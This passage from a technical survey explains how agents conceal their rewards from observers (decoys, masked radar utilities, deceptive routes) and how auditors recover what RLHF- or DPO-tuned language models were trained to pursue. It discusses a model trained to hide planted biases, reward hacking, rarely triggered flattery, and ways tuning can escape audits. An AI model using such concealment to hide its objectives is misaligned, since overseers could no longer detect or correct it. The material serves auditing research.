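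The method also tends to produce deterministic policies, which make the agent's next action easier to predict. Chirra and colleagues tried two ways of adding randomness. Both protected the reward about as well as the original method, but one let the return fall slightly below the floor.

### Using decoys

In the network problem from the first section, Kim and colleagues hid a real machine among decoys and defined three kinds of deception. *Diversionary* deception is meant to lead the attacker to any false conclusion, and *targeted* deception to a particular one. *Equivocal* deception is meant to make a real machine and a chosen decoy look equally important, so it hides the truth rather than suggesting something false as the other two do.

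All three change how often the machines visit each state and take each action, which misleads an attacker who assumes these frequencies reflect what matters to the owner. The next table gives the results for one real machine and four decoys, at the mildest settings that Kim and colleagues judged successful. The attacker used a neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL.

| Deception | Share of best return | Attacks on the real machine, out of 100 |
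|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99–100 |
| Diversionary | 98.04% | 0 |
| Targeted | 99.95% | 0 |
| Equivocal | 99.99% | 36 |

The losses are small partly because the decoys' rewards are only 1% as large as the real machine's, so the four decoys together can contribute at most 4/104, or about 3.8%, of the total return. Even if they spent all their time misleading the attacker and earned nothing, the owner would still keep about 96%. The ranger has no decoys and bears the full loss from every misleading trip to B. The experiment therefore shows that deception sacrifices little reward for an owner who can use decoys, but not that this is true in general.

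Kim and colleagues also prove that the loss is at most proportional to the strength of the deception, but this bound is loose. With two real machines and three decoys, the first setting that stopped all attacks on real machines kept 99.07% of the return, while the theorem guarantees only about 67%.

Stronger deception wasn't always more effective. When Kim and colleagues strengthened diversionary deception, attacks on the single real machine rose from 0 to 42 out of 100, then fell to 22 at the highest setting. Random guessing would hit it 20 times. Stronger deception can increase attacks because the method rewards any departure from honest behaviour, including some that still make the real machine look important.

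An attacker can still learn a lot under equivocal deception. In the 100 runs behind the table, the attacker never chose any of the three unused decoys, so only two machines could have been the real one. Targeted deception drew all 100 attacks to the intended decoy, but Kim and colleagues counted only the attacker's first choice. After one failed attack, a real intruder could rule out that decoy and look again.

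### Radars that barely pass the test

An observer can probe a cognitive radar and apply Afriat's test, which checks whether any utility function explains the radar's responses. Krishnamurthy describes a defence in which the radar changes its responses slightly so that its true utility function only just passes the test. The observer will then have less confidence in that function than in one that passes by a wide *margin*. This misleads an observer who assumes that each response is the best one the radar could make within its constraints.

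We can see the loss in the example of the ranger, who has 12 litres of fuel a day. On Monday, an hour in the north uses 1 litre and an hour in the south uses 2, and on Tuesday these rates are reversed. If the utility of x hours in the north and y in the south is (√x + √y)², the best plan is 8 hours in the north and 2 in the south on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday. The margin depends on how far each plan would exceed the fuel budget on the other day.

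| Monday's hours in north and south (reversed on Tuesday) | Litres over budget on the other day | Utility per day | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 6 | 18.0 | 0% |
| 6 and 3 | 3 | 17.5 | 3% |
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 16.0 | 11% |

The ranger can halve the excess for a loss of 3%, but removing it completely means a loss of 11%. Krishnamurthy reports a similar pattern in simulated radars, where small losses in performance can substantially mask the utility.

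However, the true utility function is still in the set that passes the test, at its edge. An observer who keeps the whole set, as Krishnamurthy recommends elsewhere, has not ruled out the true function. An observer who knows about the masking could even begin the search at the edge.

Krishnamurthy and two co-authors developed this defence in *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021). In 2022, Pattanayak and colleagues extended it to an adversary that measures the radar's responses with errors. The radar then tries to maximise the chance that a statistical test classifies it as not maximising any utility, while limiting how much performance it loses.

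*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), by the same three researchers, considers an adversary that controls the radar's utility function and wants to learn its budget constraint. The radar hides the constraint by deliberately violating it. In a simulation with 100 probes, more masking required larger violations. This supports the general technique but is not evidence about hiding a reward, because the adversary already knows the utility function.

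### What changes when the observer knows the method

A ranger who misleads by a fixed method still acts on the true reward, but through an unusual decision rule. If the poacher knows this rule, premise (b) holds again, and the leak argument applies again as long as different rewards still lead to different behaviour.

Suppose the poacher considers (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0) equally likely, and the first is true. The table compares a poacher who thinks the ranger is honest with one who knows the ranger's method.

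| Ranger's method | Reward per day | Honest-ranger assumption | Knows the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the best site | 3 | A is best | A is best |
| Always go to the second-best site | 2 | B is best | A is best |
| Toss a fair coin each day between the top two | 2.5 | A and B are equally good | Can't tell whether A or B is best |

Showing the false lowers the ranger's reward by a full point a day in the second row, yet it gives no protection from a poacher who knows the method. The coin works because the ranger behaves the same way under both candidates, so the behaviour contains no information about which one is true. However, this also limits the ranger's average reward over the two cases to at most 2.5.

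One compromise is for the ranger to pick a site at random once, choosing the best with probability 75% and the second-best with probability 25%, and then go there every day. The ranger earns 2.75 on average, and a poacher who knows the method can never be more than 75% sure which site is best. As with noise on the reward, repeating the draw every morning would remove this protection, and the poacher could tell the sites apart after about 12 days.

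Deception can therefore protect a reward even from an informed observer, but only if a different reward could have produced the same behaviour. A false signal must be one the ranger would sometimes send honestly. The methods above don't guarantee this, so we need to know how they perform against observers who expect them.

### Observers who suspect deception

Chirra and colleagues built two observers that account for the agent visiting misleading places as well as valuable ones. Both divide the agent's visits into clusters and recover a reward from one cluster. One observer picks a cluster at random, and the other picks the one the agent visits most. Both did worse than ordinary IRL. Chirra and colleagues conclude that ordinary IRL is still the better strategy for the observer, because the agent must earn at least the required minimum reward and so must spend some time in valuable places.

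This is a weak test, because neither observer uses its knowledge of how the agent chooses misleading places. An observer with a list of candidate rewards could run the method on each one and see which produced the observed behaviour. Without a list, the observer could run it on thousands of invented rewards and train a model to infer the reward from behaviour. Chirra and colleagues have published their code, so the owner can't assume that an adversary lacks it. Their results show that two simple corrections fail, but don't show whether a well-informed observer would also fail.

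The other studies leave the same gap. Kim and colleagues leave adversaries who can expect deception to future work. Pattanayak and colleagues end both of their 2022 papers by asking what happens when the adversary knows about the masking. The study of hidden destinations warned its human participants about deception but did not describe the agents' methods to them. The researchers knew of one goal-recognition algorithm that allows for deception, but ruled it out because they had based their irrational agent on the same idea.

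### Observers who learn the truth afterwards

An observer that can learn from experience doesn't need a description of the deception method. For example, a thief who follows cash trucks will eventually see where each one stops, and can compare that with how the trip began. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested deceptive agents against this kind of observer in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*.

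Their observer is a neural network first trained on honest, efficient routes. On each trip, it sees roughly the first half of the path and guesses which of five destinations the agent is heading for. It then sees the whole path and the true destination, and updates its model. The researchers ran each experiment 100 times, with 400 trips per run.

The ambiguous agent from the earlier study did well at first because the observer had never seen deceptive routes. But the agent kept using much the same routes, and the observer learned to interpret them. By the last trip, the observer identified the true destination early in the path. A later method for hiding destinations also lost its effect.

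The ranger would have the same problem. Walking east first on every trip to A fools the poacher only until the poacher has seen a few of those trips end. Starting every trip with four steps north would not reveal the destination, however many trips the poacher had seen, because the ranger would take the same steps to B.

Cao and colleagues also built an agent that changes its routes as the observer learns. After each trip, it receives the observer's guess and adjusts its policy, trying to anticipate the observer's next update. Over all 400 trips, it kept the observer's confidence in the true destination lower than any other agent did, though its paths were slightly longer. An agent that only reacted to the latest guess kept falling behind the observer.

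In another test, pirates tried to intercept the agent by heading for the destination the observer rated most likely. They caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the adaptive agent's capture rate rose most slowly.

The experiment favours the adaptive agent in two ways. The observer reports its guesses to the agent after every trip, which few real adversaries would do. It also makes only one small update after each trip, based on that trip alone, whereas a serious adversary would keep all its records and retrain on them.

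It is also unclear how often the destination changed. Cao and colleagues write in one place that they drew a new destination for every trip, and in another that they drew a starting point and destination once for each experiment. If the destination stayed the same, an observer who learned it after the first trip could have guessed correctly on the other 399 without looking at the path. The adaptive agent's success would then be better evidence that this observer learned slowly than that the agent hid its goal well. The failure of fixed deception is more convincing, because even this limited observer learned to see through it.

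## Inferring what a language model was trained to pursue

The developer of a language model tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can keep the reward model secret from users, but users still see the language model's answers.

The decision problem is simpler than most of the earlier ones because the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, so the observer has no dynamics to learn. However, tuning only shifts tendencies the language model already had, which complicates the inference.

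### Why a tuned model is close to soft-optimal

A developer who maximised the reward alone could end up with a model that gives one high-scoring answer every time, or that drifts into text the reward model can't judge. To prevent this, the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. For each prompt x, tuning looks for the answer probabilities π(y|x) that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

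where π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing the KL divergence as the average of log(π/π₀) over the tuned model's answers, and splitting that logarithm in two, turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\right]+\beta H(\pi).$$

This is the objective of a soft-optimal agent at temperature β. The only change is that the reward now includes a bonus for answers the original model was already likely to give. The soft-optimal rule makes π proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve this for the reward:

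$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the tuned model's probabilities sum to one. The first term is the *implicit reward*.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan, and the model can give only a flattering answer or a frank one. The reward is 1 for flattery and 0 for frankness, and β is 0.5.

| Answer | Original model | Tuned model | Ratio | Implicit reward |
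|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 10% | 45.1% | 4.51 | 0.753 |
| Frank | 90% | 54.9% | 0.61 | −0.247 |

The implicit rewards differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do. An observer with only the tuned model would see it give the frank answer more often and conclude that the reward slightly favours frankness. Comparing the tuned model with the original shows that the reward disfavours frankness.

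The term β log Z(x), here 0.247, is the same for every answer to a prompt. An observer who doesn't know it can still work out which answer to a prompt is better and by how much, but can't compare answers to different prompts. The term is the one-step counterpart of potential shaping, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by such a term produce the same tuned model. An observer who doesn't know β also can't determine the scale of the reward.

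Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula for a training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which puts the log-ratio in place of the reward and adjusts the language model until the log-ratios predict which answers people preferred. A developer who uses DPO has no separate reward model to hide. Anyone with the models from before and after DPO training can compute the reward that DPO fitted, apart from its scale, even if training stopped early.

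### What can go wrong with the log-ratio

The formula uses the probability that each model assigns to the same answer. Anyone who can download both models can compute this by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's successive *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. Someone who can only ask the models questions can't estimate it by counting how often the answer appears, because a particular answer of 100 tokens may never come up twice.

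An observer can also learn from a model's probabilities what it has been trained to favour, even when its answers give no sign of it. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model's log-ratio to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network once. The model never produced a correct cycle, but its log-ratio ranked correct cycles above incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs.

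A log-ratio between two models does not show that anyone trained a reward into either of them. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, point out that, under mild conditions, any two models define an implicit reward that would turn one into the other. They computed the reward that would turn Google's Gemma 2 2B into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, using a prompt that asks for the greatest thing ever in one word. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. Llama was not made by tuning Gemma, so this reward describes a difference between the two models, not an objective that anyone pursued. An observer who substitutes a similar model for the true original will mix such differences into the inferred reward.

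The log-ratio can also be large for tokens that both models almost never produce. If a meaningless token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its log-ratio is 6.9, far above the 1.5 for the flattering answer. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. When they tuned Gemma to favour ten words about authority, this score identified those words better than any other measure they tried. But the weighted score doesn't estimate the reward, because it also depends on how likely each token is.

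If ordinary RLHF stops short of the optimum, the formula gives the reward for which the finished model would have been optimal, which may not be the one the developer used. For example, if tuning stops when flattery has reached only 25%, the implicit rewards differ by 0.55 instead of 1. With many possible answers, the inferred rewards are less accurate for some answers than for others. Suppose a third answer has a reward of 5, but the original model gives it only one time in a million. At the optimum, the tuned model would give it 1.3% of the time. But if the model never produces it during tuning, the reward model never scores it. Its probability may then hardly change, in which case the observer will infer that its reward is ordinary.

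### Reading a reward from one model

Some recent work derives a reward from a single model's *logits*, without an original model for comparison. Logits are the raw scores that a language model gives to each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that these logits are the optimal Q-values for a particular IRL problem, assuming that the training text comes from near-optimal experts. The observer can then calculate each token's reward by subtracting the value of what follows from its logit, as IQ-Learn does with Q-values. *LC-ERD* (2026) gives a version of the same argument and concludes that ordinary pretraining builds a reward function into a model.

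Each new state is just the text so far plus one token, so without discounting the reward for a token is

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s').$$

The intermediate values cancel over a whole answer. If the value after the last token is zero, the total is the log-probability of the answer plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The method therefore treats likely text as good text. That score may be useful if the training text was good, but it gives little information about what later tuning rewarded. For the tuned model in the table, it would again put frankness slightly ahead.

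IRL can also train language models. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) adapted a method related to IQ-Learn to fine-tune language models on example text, and extracted rewards in the process.

### When the observer sees only answers

An observer without any probabilities can still recover the reward by learning to tell the two models' answers apart. Suppose one answer to the business question came from each model, one flattering and one frank. The odds that the flattering one came from the tuned model are

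$$\frac{0.451\times 0.9}{0.549\times 0.1}\approx 7.4=e^{2}.$$

The log odds are 2, and multiplying by β gives the true difference in reward, 1. A classifier trained to identify which answer came from the tuned model therefore learns the reward divided by β, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier to pick out the tuned model's answer to a prompt from a set that also included four answers from the original model. To check the recovered rewards, they tuned copies of Llama-2-7B against five reward models they had access to. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. More data helped up to a point, with the correlation rising from 0.79 for 5,000 pairs to 0.89 for 50,000.

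They then tuned the original model again, using the recovered reward. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the new model's answers to those of the first tuned model in 46–49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. The second round of tuning used the same training settings as the first, which an outsider would have to guess.

A competitor who wants only to copy the behaviour doesn't need the reward. Running DPO directly on the two models' answers gave a slightly closer copy than using the recovered reward, with a win rate of 49.6% against 48.1%. The recovered reward is more useful to someone who wants to score other answers or find out what the tuning favoured.

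### How much the recovered rewards disagree

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then inferred a reward using maximum-margin IRL, which, like Ng and Russell's linear program, favours the reward that scores the agent's behaviour furthest above the alternatives. The reward was a weighted sum of the language model's internal features, fitted to score non-toxic text above toxic text, with an extra penalty when it scored toxic text higher.

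The recovered reward classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. For a badly tuned version of the smaller model, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing, so the method can detect failed tuning.

These figures probably overstate how much the models' behaviour revealed about their objective. They measure agreement with human toxicity labels, not with the reward used in tuning, and the training text was already sorted into toxic and non-toxic. An auditor looking for an unknown objective would have no such labels. Tuning also barely changed the larger model, lowering its estimated chance of a toxic continuation only from 23.7% to 22.2%, yet the reward recovered from that model was the more accurate one.

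Joselowitz and colleagues also kept the reward from each of 60 passes through the training data. For the smaller model, they show eight rewards that classified text about equally well but scored it differently. Some gave toxic text large penalties, while others gave non-toxic text large bonuses. Part of the difference may be a constant added to every score, which would be harmless. The researchers see the variety as an advantage because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task, but it also leaves an auditor unable to tell which reward the model was tuned on.

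Several of the same researchers later measured the ambiguity with Bayesian IRL in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025). They use pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the original model and one from the tuned model. Their formula for the probability of a pair is the classifier's formula above with a single competitor. When they tuned Llama models against toxicity, the average recovered reward scored the tuned model's answer higher in 75% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. For helpfulness, both figures were about 73%. Even the true reward would fall short of 100%, because the original model's answer is sometimes better.

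The researchers fed in the data in five rounds, and the range of plausible rewards narrowed each time. The final range was much narrower than after a single round of inference, but accuracy on pairs was no better (75.2% against 76.0%). Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so if both runs used the same data, the extra certainty must come from the approximation the researchers used.

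Tuning fresh models on the inferred rewards was more informative. A model tuned on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. An auditor who stopped after the first round would have had a reward that fitted the evidence reasonably well but described a very different objective from the true one.

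The Bayesian method also shows where its estimate is unreliable. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and used the uncertainty in the reward to pick out the answers to those prompts. In a random pair of one affected and one normal answer, the affected one had the higher uncertainty 86–88% of the time. A toxicity classifier's score did little better than chance, at 55–58%. But when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this uncertainty roughly measures how unusual the features are. An auditor can therefore use it to spot unfamiliar text, but not to tell whether the model pursues something different there.

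### Looking for an objective nobody has described

Auditors often don't know what they are looking for. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits of a tuned model and its original on ordinary web text. In each context, the difference in logits ranks next tokens in the same order as the log-ratio. The method lists the 100 tokens whose logits tuning raised most in each context, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. With the recommended settings it covers 30,000 contexts, so a token raised by chance in one context ranks low in the final count.

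The researchers tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, built for an auditing game. Its makers had trained it on 52 false claims about what AI reward models prefer, such as chocolate in every recipe, and had then trained it to hide the resulting biases. The top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. The researchers matched tokens to at least a third of the 52 biases.

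Kocher and colleagues had the list of biases when they did the matching. An auditor without that list could learn from "Kotlin" where to look, but not that the bias is against one particular feature of Kotlin code. They therefore recommend the method as a first pass before more targeted investigation.

Beigi and colleagues look instead for *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score without giving a better answer. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the recovered reward into separate features, and find those that contribute unusually much to the scores of known hacks. In a model biased towards long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for repetition and needless caveats. Penalising the suspicious features in an overcautious model cut its refusal rate on harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of hacks, so it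 is better at explaining known faults than at finding unsuspected ones.

### The developer's interest and the auditor's

A developer may want to keep a reward model secret because it was expensive to build or because it would help competitors train their own models. An auditor wants to know whether the tuned model pursues something its developer didn't intend or disclose. Inferring what the model was trained to pursue could help either a competitor or an auditor, depending on who has the access needed to do it.

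| Method | What it needs from both models | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | The probability of any chosen answer | The reward for that answer, up to scale and a prompt-only term |
| Beigi and colleagues | Many answers to the same prompts | A reward model that can score new answers |
| Bou and colleagues | Paired answers, and features that describe them | A range of reward models and their uncertainty |
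| Diff Mining | Logits, and the same set of tokens | Words that tuning made more likely |

A developer who hides the probabilities blocks the first and last methods in the table but not the other two. Withholding the original model is a stronger defence because every method compares it with the trained model, but this also prevents independent auditors from using these methods.

The developer can avoid this conflict by giving an auditor private access to both models. Even if the developer also shared the reward model, the auditor would still have reason to infer a reward from the two models, because the recovered reward describes how the model changed rather than what the developer tried to teach it. If the recovered reward disagrees with the reward model, tuning may have stopped early, or something else may have shaped the model.

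### Limits for auditors

A tuned model need not be maximising any single reward. Developers often tune in several stages, and the log-ratio between the last model and the first combines them. Suppose the first stage uses reward r₁ with penalty β₁, and the second starts from the resulting model and uses r₂ with β₂. If both reach their optimum, then

$$\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}+\text{a term that depends only on }x.$$

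An auditor without the intermediate model can infer only the sum of the stages' rewards. If the first stage rewarded frankness and the second rewarded flattery, the two could cancel out and the auditor would detect neither. The formula also returns a reward for stages that didn't use one, for the same reason it returned one for turning Gemma into Llama. As with any agent whose decision rule is unknown, the fit alone can't show that the model was trained on the inferred reward.

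Test prompts cover only a small part of the inputs a model may receive. One of the 52 biases in the auditing game concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and Diff Mining found it only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. Another, about writing probabilities as odds, appeared on a set of school mathematics problems. Rarer triggers are harder to find. If a model flatters only users who mention that they are investors, and one prompt in 10,000 mentions this, an auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of never seeing the flattery.

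Even a reward that fits the tested prompts may not predict behaviour elsewhere. Studies of how well implicit rewards predict human preferences give some idea of the problem. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with a separately trained reward model on five kinds of unfamiliar data. The implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less at worst. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on wording. In tests on six language models, implicit rewards did worse than separate reward models when answers were paraphrased or translated, but about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Raising the log-ratio of one answer can leave the log-ratio of another answer with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. So an auditor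 who finds that tuning discouraged a blunt "this plan will fail" can't assume that it discouraged the same verdict in other words.

The experiments on recovered rewards above also assume that the decision problem ends with each answer. A model that runs commands and reads the results makes a series of decisions, so the unknown prompt-only term becomes full potential shaping. The auditor could then predict the wrong action once the model's tools or surroundings change, as with the two-site ranger.
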